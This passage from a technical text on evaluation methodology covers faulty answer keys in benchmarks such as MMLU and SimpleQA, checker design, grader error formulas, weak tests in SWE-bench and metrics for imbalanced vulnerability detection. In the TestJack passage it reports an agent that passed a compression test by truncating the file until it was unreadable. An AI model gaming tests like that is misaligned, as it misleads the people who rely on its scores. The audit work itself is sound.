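A year later, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, mostly by removing near-duplicates, questions whose source websites restricted AI companies' use of their content, and overrepresented topics. A check for conflicting sources removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, or 12%. This is not an estimate of how much of the original benchmark was faulty, because earlier steps had favored questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong, and such questions are more likely to have a wrong or ambiguous reference answer.

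Haas and colleagues also replaced many single numbers in the answer key with ranges. They kept exact answers for small counts, but generally allowed a margin of about 1% for numbers from 51 to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. On the same 1,073 questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those the model attempted.) They didn't always change the wording of the questions to match. For example, one question still asks for "the exact number of visitors" to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, but the key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Asking for an approximate number would make it clear that the answer doesn't have to be exact.

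Overall, scores on the revised benchmark were close to those on the original. Removing faulty questions made the benchmark easier, but the revision also selected for hard questions. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and two newer Claude models lost 4.0 and 4.4, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o and an earlier Claude had helped select the hard questions, which probably explains at least part of those losses. These score changes therefore don't show how much the faulty answers had distorted each model's original score.

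### Multiple-choice items with several right options or none

A multiple-choice item seems to guarantee a single answer, but two of its options may be right, or none. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts review 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the collection of exam questions. They estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty:

| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU |
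|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Several right options | 1.54% |
| Wrong option in the key | 1.42% |
| No right option | 0.62% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |

The right option was sometimes missing because someone had cut the original five options to four. One formal logic item listed (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as the right answer and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as a wrong one, though the two formulas are equivalent.

The benchmark-wide estimate of questions with several right options is less certain than its two decimal places suggest, because more than three quarters of it comes from 11 questions. These were among the 100 sampled from professional law, by far the largest subject.

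These faults limit how high a score can go. Suppose a perfect model picks at random between two right options, and among all four when none is right. It would lose about 0.8 percentage points on questions with two right options, 0.5 on those with none and 1.4 on those with a wrong key. It would therefore score about 97%, even if it lost no points on the unclear questions.

Removing the faulty questions raised scores a great deal in the worst subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 57% on all questions to 93% on the sound ones. Among the ten models ranked on the sound questions, it rose from eighth place to a four-way tie for first. Gema and colleagues report a rise from 16th place to first, which overstates the change because the first ranking covers dozens of models and the second only ten. Only 43 questions were sound, so one more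 correct answer was enough to move a model from fifth place to first.

At least one of the reported changes cannot be right. GPT-4's score on human sexuality reportedly fell from 91% to 43% when only the 83 sound questions were counted. The subject has 131 questions, so 91% means about 12 mistakes. Even if all 12 were on sound questions, GPT-4 would have scored 86% on them. The reported drop seems more likely to come from an error in matching or reading the responses than from removing the faulty questions.

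Gema and colleagues also noticed that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on the faulty items as on the rest, and suggested that the models may have memorized the answer key. But most of the faulty items in those two subjects had several right options, so a model could have chosen the keyed one without having seen it. Choosing keyed answers that are plainly wrong would be better evidence of memorization.

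Later audits suggest that adding options to a question can make this fault more common. Balepur and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found correct distractors in 10% of items in MMLU and 22% in MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. One item asks how much an atomic number changes, and its options include both "zero", the keyed answer, and "does not change". By contrast, filtering HellaSwag to produce GoldenSwag reduced the share of items with several right options from 18% to 4%. The judge's figure for MMLU is more than six times the experts' estimate, so the differences between versions are more informative than the percentages.

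*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports that an automated audit disputed the answer key for 93 of 827 MMLU-Pro items, or 11.2%. The items had been selected for an experiment, so the rate may not apply to the whole benchmark. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026), which added borrowed options to existing questions, records whether each audited item has one valid answer, several, or none that the auditors could verify. It separately records whether the keyed answer is valid, because an item can have two valid answers and a key that matches neither.

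It is harder to establish whether such faults change the ranking of models. When Balepur and colleagues removed items with at least two writing flaws of any kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first among ten models and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. But even removing the same number of items at random moved each of them by one place. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out that the remaining items may also differ in content and difficulty. A better test would be to repair the faulty items and run every model on both versions.

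### How models respond to faulty items

A designer might hope that models would point out such faults. Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Boundary*, tested this with 150 ordinary multiple-choice items, 150 from which they had removed the right option, and 150 with several right options. A response to the last kind counted as correct only if it listed all the right options and no others. GPT-4o gave these results:

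| Instructions | One right option | No right option | Several right options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, covering every kind of answer | 89.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Vague, without details | 93.3% | 4.7% | 0% |
| Detailed, then asked to review its answer | 16.7% | 40.0% | 0% |

When given vague instructions, GPT-4o almost always failed to recognize questions with no correct option. Asking it to review its answer helped on those questions but greatly reduced its accuracy on ordinary ones, so a general request to reconsider is not a good way to find faulty questions.

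The scores of zero on items with several right options are harder to interpret. A model that always names just one option will fail every such item, whether or not it can identify a second right option. Errors in reading the responses may also have affected the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12.7% on ordinary items with detailed instructions, but at least 98% in another experiment in the same study, which used MMLU-Pro questions with up to nine options. In the first experiment, 35% of its responses contained none of the expected keywords, and a second model had to interpret them.

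These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may detect more faults. A designer who uses models to find faulty items should ask them directly, in a separate run, which options are right and whether there could be none or several. A person should then check every item where the response differs from the key.

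## Grading with a checker when many answers are right

Some of the most useful tasks have many good answers. Two programs can solve the same problem without sharing a line, a theorem can have several proofs, and two delivery routes can be equally short. Keeping only items with a unique answer would exclude most programming, planning and optimization. A checker suits these tasks better, as it did the topological orders in NLGraph and the river crossings in Shojaee and colleagues' test. For a proof in a formal language, software such as Lean can check every step, whichever proof the model gives.

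### The parts of a checker

Suppose a question gives an undirected graph and asks for a shortest path from A to D. The edges, with their lengths, are A–B (2), B–D (2), A–C (1), C–D (3) and A–D (5). The paths A, B, D and A, C, D both have length 4. A checker can accept either one by working in four steps:

1. Read the path from the response. The prompt can make this easier by asking for a last line such as "Path: A, B, D".
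2. Test validity. The path must start at A, end at D and follow an edge at every step.
3. Test optimality. The program adds up the lengths and compares the total with the shortest distance, which a standard algorithm computes from the graph. It needs only the number 4, not a list of all the shortest paths.
4. Deal with output that it cannot read. The response scores zero, but the program records it as missing and not as a wrong path.

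| Last line of the response | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Path: A, B, D | Correct |
| Path: A, C, D | Correct |
| Path: A, D | Valid but too long (5) |
| Path: A, B, C, D | Invalid, because no edge joins B and C |
| Path: A, B, D or A, D | Rejected, because it gives two answers |
| The shortest distance is 4. | Missing, because it gives no path |

Extracting the answer from a response is the first step in grading, and it can matter as much as the others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH by up to 10 points. In Snorkel AI's *SnorkelGraph*, a set of 200 graph problems, GPT-4o rewrites each final answer in a standard form and a program then validates it. This handles answers written with arrows, brackets or full sentences, but GPT-4o might also correct a mistake as it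 rewrites. Giving it only the response, without the graph, makes that less likely.

A model may give no answer because it reaches the limit on response length. With a limit of 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) per response, Grok 4 often gave no final answer on SnorkelGraph and scored 61%. It scored 69.5% with four times the limit. A missing answer is still a failure if the limit is part of the task, but readers need to know how many answers were missing to separate these failures from wrong answers.

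### The four outcomes in GraphArena

*GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a checker of this kind on 10,000 graph problems. The checker sorts responses into correct, suboptimal (valid but not the best), infeasible (breaking the problem's rules) and missing.

One problem lists five researchers and who has worked with whom, and asks for the largest group in which everyone has worked with everyone else. The right answer has four members. Llama 3 8B named four people, but two of them, Claudiu and Fabien, had never worked together. A grader that checked only the group's size would have accepted this answer. GPT-4o named a valid group of three, which the same grader would have treated like any other wrong answer.

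The table shows results for 2024 models on the larger graphs of six NP-complete tasks, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The suboptimal and missing shares are calculated from the rates that Tang and colleagues published.

| Model | Correct | Suboptimal | Infeasible | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2% | 44.7% | 47.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 3.0% |
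| Gemma 7B | 0.9% | 30.3% | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.7% | 20.7% | 42.1% | 36.5% |

Gemma and Qwen have similarly low accuracy but fail in different ways. Gemma always gave a readable answer, but more than two thirds of its answers broke the rules. Over a third of Qwen's responses contained no usable answer, so its score may reflect its output format as much as its reasoning.

Scoring suboptimal answers also requires a baseline, because some valid answers take no skill. One of the tasks is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge. A model that always listed every node would get a perfect score for validity, like the agent that passes by doing nothing. Reporting how far each answer falls short of the best one would reveal the model's lack of skill.

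These accuracies are also out of date. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* reports that GPT-4o-mini reached 97.5% on nine of the ten tasks when it designed an algorithm and wrote a program, compared with 35.1% when it reasoned in words.

A checker can also reveal errors in the answer key if a question requires evidence for the answer. GraphWiz includes questions about whether a graph has a Hamiltonian path, which visits every node once, but stores only yes or no as the answer. The program that computed the stored answers stopped at its first dead end. For one graph with the edges 0–1, 0–2, 0–3, 0–4, 1–3 and 3–4, it stored "no", although 2, 0, 1, 3, 4 is a Hamiltonian path. If the question had required a path, a checker would have accepted this one and shown that the key was wrong.

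### False acceptance and false rejection

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. In a false acceptance it accepts a wrong response, and in a false rejection it rejects a right one. Let a be the model's true accuracy, f the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts, and r the share of right responses that it rejects. The measured accuracy is then

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f.

With a = 0.30, f = 0.10 and r = 0.02, this gives 0.294 + 0.070 = 0.364, so a model that solves 30% of the items scores 36.4%. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when ar = (1 − a)f, which here means a true accuracy of 83%. The score is too high below that accuracy and too low above it, so the same checker can inflate scores on a hard test and lower them on an easy one.

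If f and r are the same for every model, the ranking stays the same, but differences between scores are multiplied by 1 − f − r, or 0.88 in this example. However, f can vary between models because they make different kinds of errors. A better model, with a = 0.33, would score 33.7% and rank below the first one if its wrong answers were easier to recognize and f were only 0.02.

### Special judges and weak tests in programming

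A programming benchmark usually runs each program on a set of inputs and compares its outputs with stored ones. If there are too few inputs, incorrect programs can pass. HumanEval and MBPP, two early benchmarks, had this problem, and in 2023 a project called EvalPlus generated new inputs by varying the existing ones. This gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests.

When a problem has several valid outputs, programming contests grade it with a "special judge", a checker written for that problem. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several valid outputs.

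Researchers can avoid building their own tests by submitting solutions to the contest site. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) evaluated its system on Codeforces, where it ranked in the top 54.3% on average over ten contests. But repeated evaluation requires tests that researchers can run themselves, and Codeforces keeps its tests private. The original CodeContests dataset, released with AlphaCode, therefore relied largely on generated tests and had no special judges.

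Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million contest submissions, already labeled right or wrong, through the tests for 10,166 CodeContests problems. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The two main causes were the lack of special judges and invalid inputs, such as a graph with a cycle in a topological sorting problem. Only 67.1% of the generated inputs met their problem's conditions.

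CodeContests+ uses a language model to classify each problem by whether it allows several outputs. If the problem doesn't, the model picks a ready-made checker, such as one that ignores capitals in yes/no answers or allows a small error in decimals. If the problem does, the model writes a special judge, which it has to revise if the judge rejects the sample output printed in the problem. This test catches only false rejections, since a judge that accepted everything would pass. Submissions labeled as correct or incorrect are a better test because they include wrong programs. With the largest set of new inputs, almost twice as many problems as before had tests that correctly judged at least 90% of both the correct and the incorrect programs.

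*Klear-CodeTest* (2025) adds a second step in which a model reviews and repairs each special judge. On 700 problems that needed a special judge, the pass rate rose by 27.5%. A higher pass rate alone could also mean that the judges had become too lenient.

The benchmark in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) leaves out every problem that needs a special judge, on the grounds that multiple correct outputs make grading inconsistent. This is safe if the grader uses exact match, but it removes an entire type of problem, where the program has to construct any object that meets some conditions. Wang and colleagues compare datasets and list seven without custom checkers, including LiveCodeBench, APPS and TACO. Any such dataset has to drop problems with several correct outputs or grade them unfairly.

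### Strict and weak tests in software engineering benchmarks

In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, an agent has to repair or extend real software. Both benchmarks grade its changes, called a patch, with tests from the developers' original fix. Because the developers wrote those tests to confirm one solution, the tests can reject correct patches and also accept incorrect ones.

In its audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that 35.5% had tests that required code details the task description didn't specify, and another 18.8% had tests for features it didn't mention. In one task, the description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but the original fix repaired three faults and the tests check all three.

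In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) searched every task in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro for tests that a reasonable fix could fail. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and flagged a task when both models found such a test. This flagged 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro tasks. One flagged task is to stop a date form from crashing on a very large year. Its test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", which the description never mentions.

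Aggarwal and Hu also measured the models' errors on tasks already known to be faulty or sound. The models flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones. With these rates, the formula for measured accuracy can be solved for the true share of faulty tasks, which stays at about 23% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, the models caught only 78% of known faults, so if they wrongly flagged 4% of sound tasks there too, the true share would be about 42%. Both corrections are rough because the known cases were unusually clear.

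To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests flagged as strict, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. But looser tests also let through some wrong patches. When the researchers forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of wrongly rejected patches.

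Other audits looked for wrong patches that pass. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had a language model write plausible but faulty patches for SWE-bench Verified and then added tests to catch them. One original test used only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that couldn't handle a password stored as a number. The stronger tests rejected a fifth of the top 30 agents' previously passing patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stronger tests can also be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on details of the original fix.

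*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines each accepted patch separately. A model looks for a requirement in the task that the patch may violate and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the original solution passes it, the patch fails it, and a second model agrees that the task asks for this behavior. In one task, the official tests checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. An agent passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it unreadable.

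| Audit | Benchmark | What the share measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks with tests that are too strict | 23% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Pro | Tasks with tests that are too strict | 35% |
| OpenAI, automated review | SWE-bench Pro | Tasks broken in any way | 27.4% |
| OpenAI, human review | SWE-bench Pro | Tasks broken in any way | 34.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patches that are wrong | 19.8% |
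| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patches that are wrong | 7.6% |
| Yao and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | Accepted patches that are wrong | 29.2% |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | Accepted patches that are wrong | 43.5% |

The two estimates of wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified differ partly because Yu and colleagues tested patches from 30 agents, while Yao and colleagues tested only patches by GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates also depend on the testing method. A cheaper version of TestJack, which reuses tests written for one patch on all other patches for the same task, rejected 1,863 patches on three benchmarks. The full version rejected only about half of those. The high figure for DeepSWE, whose designers wrote new tests specifically to avoid this weakness, is therefore good evidence that there is a problem, but the size of the problem is less certain.

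The share of accepted patches that are wrong is also smaller than the false acceptance rate f. Suppose the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* classified every patch by the leading agent correctly, and the original tests rejected no correct ones. Then 37.8% of the agent's patches were wrong, and the original tests accepted wrong patches amounting to 16.6% of all its patches, so f was 16.6/37.8, or 44%.

Subtracting the estimated effect of strict tests from that of weak tests would not give a correct score, because a patch that passes the loosened tests may fail the stronger ones. Repairing the tasks is more reliable. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, repaired some and discarded others, leaving 642 tasks.

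### Equivalent answers in mathematics and text

For short answers, a grader can compare characters, test whether two expressions are mathematically equal, or ask a language model to judge. Comparing characters is the most likely to fail over small differences in notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists right answers that rule-based graders can reject, such as "f(x)=2x" where the answer key has "f(x) = 2 x", or an interval that ends in ∞ where the key has +∞.

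Symbolic graders, which parse both answers as mathematics, remove many of these errors but not all. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives an example in which the key lists ten integers and the response gives the same ten in two groups. The symbolic library Math-Verify rejected the response, but a modified version of the library accepted it, as did OpenAI's o3 acting as a judge.

The studies that *Checking the Checkers* reviews all found that rule-based graders seldom accept wrong mathematical answers but often reject right ones. The graders accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers, though at least 99% of what they accepted was right. A model that solves 70% of the problems would therefore score between 60% and 66%. On general science questions, the graders accepted only 35% to 58% of the right answers.

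A grader's settings can greatly change which answers it accepts. Four graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all provably equivalent to the originals. Two configurations of one library disagreed on half of them. One grader also accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more. This would happen if it allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which makes sense for a measurement but not for a count.

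Another audit in the review found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were right. The false rejection rate, r, is instead the share of right responses that the grader rejected. If the model had solved 80% of the problems and the grader had accepted no wrong answers, r would be about 16%.

A model judge is more flexible than a rule-based grader. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based grader accepted 22.2% of them, and a small model trained as a judge accepted 78.7%. This comparison favors lenient graders, because one that accepted every answer would have scored 100%. The 3.5% error rate that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found for model judges is more informative, because their test included wrong answers.

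A designer can combine the two by sending only the answers that the symbolic grader rejects to a judge. Suppose the symbolic grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, the judge rejects 3% and accepts 4%, and their mistakes are independent:

| True accuracy | Symbolic grader alone | With a judge for rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63.3% | 71.3% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 14.4% |

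The judge corrects most of the error on the easier test, but it adds more than four points on the harder one, because there are nine wrong answers for every right one and the judge may accept any of them by mistake. For a very hard test, it may be better to specify the answer format strictly and not use the judge.

### Testing the checker

A designer can test a checker before any model takes the benchmark by writing responses whose correct verdict is known:

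| Response | Correct verdict | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer itself | Accept | The stored path or number, in the format the prompt requests |
| Right answers in other forms | Accept | A tied path, 1/2 for 0.5, a set in another order, extra spaces |
| Near misses | Reject | A number off by one, a path with one missing edge, the right total for an invalid route |
| No real answer | Reject and record as missing | Empty output, a response cut off halfway, a copy of the question |
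| Several answers at once | Reject | A right and a wrong path, a list of all the options |

The reference answer is worth including even though it seems trivial. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a stored answer directly can change the mathematical expression, so that the grader compares responses with the wrong one.

Near misses are the hardest wrong outputs to think up, and a model can help to find them. In *CodeHacker* (2026), a language model writes a checker and then looks for wrong outputs that get past it. Each output that does goes into the instructions for the next version of the checker, and the process stops after a set number of failed attempts. The number of near misses a designer needs depends on the error rate they want to detect. If the checker accepts 1% of near misses, a set of 300 will reveal at least one mistake about 95% of the time.

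Invented mistakes may differ from those that models really make, so the designer should also read a random sample of real responses. Let m be the measured accuracy, u the share of accepted responses that turn out to be wrong, and v the share of rejected responses that turn out to be right. The corrected accuracy is

m(1 − u) + (1 − m)v.

In a large sample from the model that scored 36.4% with a true accuracy of 30%, about 19% of the accepted responses would be wrong and 1% of the rejected ones would be right. When a strong model scores lower than expected, it is tempting to review only the rejected responses. Reviewers who do this would find only the correct responses that were rejected, and would raise a score that was already too high.

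## Reporting scores so that remaining bias is visible

Designers can't always balance an answer key, and a model may favor one answer even on a balanced test. Readers can still separate skill from bias if the results include the right counts. Take an invented model that answers 820 items whose correct answer is yes and 180 whose correct answer is no, about the same mix as GraphQA's cycle questions. Its confusion matrix is:

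| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is yes | 779 | 41 | 820 |
| Correct answer is no | 126 | 54 | 180 |

The model gets 95% of the yes items right but only 30% of the no items.

### Four scores from the same counts

The model's accuracy is (779 + 54) / 1,000 = 83.3%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on yes items (s) and the accuracy on no items (t). For this model, (s + t) / 2 is 62.5%. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, because it gets every item of one kind right and every item of the other kind wrong. The formula needs items of both kinds, so it would not have worked on the original prime number test.

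The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the model's answers and the key. Let TP and TN be the numbers of correct yes and no answers, FP the number of wrong yes answers, and FN the number of wrong no answers. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose answers are unrelated to the key scores about 0. The invented model scores 0.33. When a model always gives the same answer, the formula divides zero by zero, and evaluators usually count the result as 0.

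The chance-corrected score is (A − c) / (1 − c), where A is the accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. The score depends on the kind of guessing. A coin toss (c = 0.5) gives 0.67, while always answering yes (c = 0.82) gives 0.07. Guessing yes as often as the model does, 90.5% of the time, gives c = 0.82 × 0.905 + 0.18 × 0.095 = 0.759 and a score of 0.31. This version is called Cohen's kappa.

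The scores disagree most clearly when we add a second model that gets 80% of each kind of item right:

| Score | First model | Second model | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.3% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 62.5% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| MCC | 0.33 | 0.50 | Counted as 0 |
| Chance-corrected, coin toss | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Chance-corrected, majority baseline | 0.07 | −0.11 | 0 |
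| Chance-corrected, Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0 |

Accuracy ranks the first model higher, although the second is much better at telling yes items from no items. Correcting accuracy by a fixed c can't change that ranking. MCC ranks the second model higher but depends on the mix of items. With equal numbers of yes and no items, the second model's MCC would be 0.60, even though its accuracy on each kind would not change. Balanced accuracy is therefore easier to compare across benchmarks.

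### Why a coin toss is the wrong floor

When accuracy is corrected against a coin toss, a program that always answers yes scores 0.64, nearly as high as the first model, because yes is the more common answer. The majority baseline is the right one for accuracy on an unbalanced answer key because it gives that program a score of zero.

A score below this floor doesn't prove that a model lacks skill. The second model scores two points below it because it gets some of the many yes items wrong, while the constant answer gets them all right. The second model's accuracy on each class shows that it has skill.

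GraphOmni's 50% baseline for cycle questions comes from this kind of coin toss, so it isn't evidence that the labels are balanced. When Xu and colleagues mention a high proportion of true labels, they are probably referring to the connectivity questions, whose baselines look like measured values.

Other figures suggest that the labels may be close to balanced anyway. One of the generators picks the number of edges uniformly between 1 and the maximum. At the hard level, with about 26 nodes per graph, this should give an average of roughly 170 edges, and more than 90% of the graphs should contain a cycle. The shortest-path questions average 179 edges for this generator, but the cycle questions average only 58. Xu and colleagues seem to have favored sparse graphs for the cycle questions, which they would need to do to get enough graphs without cycles. However, the triangle-counting graphs are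 almost as sparse, so there may be another reason.

The scores of weak models are also consistent with a balanced answer key. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 51.6% and 55.7% at every level, close to what a model would score on such a key by always giving the same answer. Counting the labels would show whether the key is balanced.

The count would be even more useful for the same researchers' test on real social and molecular graphs. They write that nearly all such graphs contain a cycle. If that is true of the ones they sampled, always answering yes would score close to 100%, which is higher than the 94.5% that o4-mini scored on the easy level.

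### Scoring two opposite items together

When a benchmark has matched items with opposite answers, designers can give credit only when a model gets both right. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, used this joint scoring in PrimeVul, a test of whether models can find security flaws in software. Each pair consists of a vulnerable function (a short piece of a program) and the same function after a developer fixed it. To get credit, a model has to label the first vulnerable and the second safe.

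Suppose a model flags each function independently with probability p, regardless of the code. It gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where the model scores 25%. Always giving the same answer (p = 0 or 1) scores 0%, and flagging 90% of functions at random scores 9%.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, tested models on 1,000 pairs from PrimeVul and other sources. The column for single functions follows from their pair results:

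| Model | Both right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Single functions right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 60.9% | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 54.7% | 0.590 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 57.9% | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 54.6% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 53.4% | 0.524 |

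F1, a common score in vulnerability detection, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags). On a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, flagging every function gives an F1 of 0.667. GPT-5.2 had the best F1 in the table, but it scored barely above 0.667 and flagged both functions in 82% of pairs. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with the share it got right.

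*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in its comparison of detection systems that look up related examples before answering. In one system, Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost everything, so it had an F1 of 0.67 but a joint score of 0.00.

The 25% joint score expected from coin flips is a misleading baseline. It is higher than the scores of 65 of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, because models tend to give two nearly identical functions the same answer. A model that solved 20% of pairs and gave the same answer to both functions in the rest would score below the coin, but it would never get both functions in a pair wrong, as the coin does a quarter of the time.

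Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. This net score is zero on average for guessing at any fixed rate. It is also closely related to balanced accuracy. The accuracy s on vulnerable functions is the share of correct pairs plus the share with both flagged. The false alarm rate, 1 − t, is the share of reversed pairs plus the share with both flagged. Subtracting the second from the first gives

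correct − reversed = s + t − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

By this measure, 30 of the 68 models were clearly better than guessing. Opus 4.8 also ranked above Qwen3-8B, which got more pairs right but reversed many more.

Judged by its net score, GPT-4 probably had a little skill on PrimeVul, though far too little to be useful. In 2024, using step-by-step reasoning, it got 12.9% of the 564 test pairs right, compared with 22.7% for a simulated random guesser, and Ding and colleagues concluded that it was no better than guessing. However, it got 73 pairs right and reversed only 47. If it couldn't tell the functions apart, both outcomes would be equally likely, and a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

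Recent papers still report PrimeVul results in different ways. *VulTriage* (2026) gives all four pair outcomes along with accuracy and F1, and *MiST* (2026) replaces ordinary accuracy with the joint score. *Reva* (2026) uses accuracy on single functions as its main measure and counts a missing verdict as "benign". On a set of pairs, a system that never produced a verdict would get 50% by that measure and zero by the joint score.

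### When positive cases are rare

The strongest objection to balancing is that the cases a test looks for are often rare in practice. Most code isn't vulnerable, so a test in which half the functions are vulnerable may not show how well a detector will work on real code.

Suppose a detector is right on 90% of vulnerable functions and 90% of safe ones. In a balanced set of 10,000 functions, it correctly flags 4,500 and wrongly flags 500, so a flag is right 90% of the time. If only 1% of the functions are vulnerable, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990, so a flag is right about 8% of the time. The detector hasn't changed, but a developer would have to examine about twelve flagged functions to find one that is vulnerable.

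Ordinary accuracy on a realistic mix of vulnerable and benign functions is also a poor guide. PrimeVul's full test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones, so always answering "benign" scores 97.3%. Ding and colleagues trained two versions of each of five models, one on PrimeVul and one on the older BigVul dataset, and tested all ten on this set. Accuracy ranged from 96.7% to 97.3%, and every version scored slightly below the majority baseline. The 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2 scored 97.0% after training on PrimeVul but got only 2.3% of the pairs right.

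Ding and colleagues propose a different measure for practical use. They adjust the detector until it flags at most 0.5% of benign functions, then report the share of vulnerable functions it misses. StarCoder2 missed 89.6% of them. Each rate is calculated within a single class, so the measure doesn't depend on how rare vulnerable functions are in the test.

### How much of PrimeVul's difficulty comes from the class ratio

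When Ding and colleagues trained and tested StarCoder2 on BigVul, its F1 was 68.3%. That BigVul-trained model scored 3.1% on PrimeVul, and a version trained on PrimeVul scored 18.1%. The rarity of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul may not explain the whole drop, because PrimeVul also removed duplicates, corrected many labels and put the newest code in the test set.

The change in the test's class ratio can explain at most about 12 of the 50 points that separate StarCoder2's F1 on BigVul from its F1 after retraining. The model's accuracy of 96.2% and F1 of 68.3% on BigVul are possible only if between 4% and 8% of the test functions were labeled "vulnerable". In PrimeVul the share is 2.7%. If the model kept the same accuracy on each class, this change would lower its F1 to no less than about 56%.

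The pair results support this. In both datasets, each pair has one vulnerable and one benign function, yet StarCoder2's joint score was 35.2% on BigVul and 2.3% on PrimeVul. The class ratio in training could still matter, so Ding and colleagues trained another model, UniXcoder, with penalties up to 40 times higher for mistakes on vulnerable functions. Its F1 rose slightly, but it still missed about 90% of vulnerable functions at the fixed false alarm rate.

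Faults in the older data probably explain much of the remaining gap. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data. In a manually checked sample, only 25% of the functions labeled vulnerable were vulnerable. The usual labeling method had labeled as vulnerable every function that a security fix changed, including those the developer had only tidied up. A model could therefore do well on BigVul by predicting which functions such fixes tend to change. PrimeVul's two labeling methods correctly labeled 86% and 92% of the functions in samples of 50.

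Ding and colleagues made these changes together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. Someone could measure this by testing the models on BigVul after removing only the duplicates, and again after also correcting the labels.

### Balance first, then reweight

The two aims need different numbers from the same evaluation. A balanced test measures discrimination, the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones, and gives a precise accuracy for each class. To predict how a detector will do in use, an evaluator can then reweight those accuracies to the expected share of positive cases, π:

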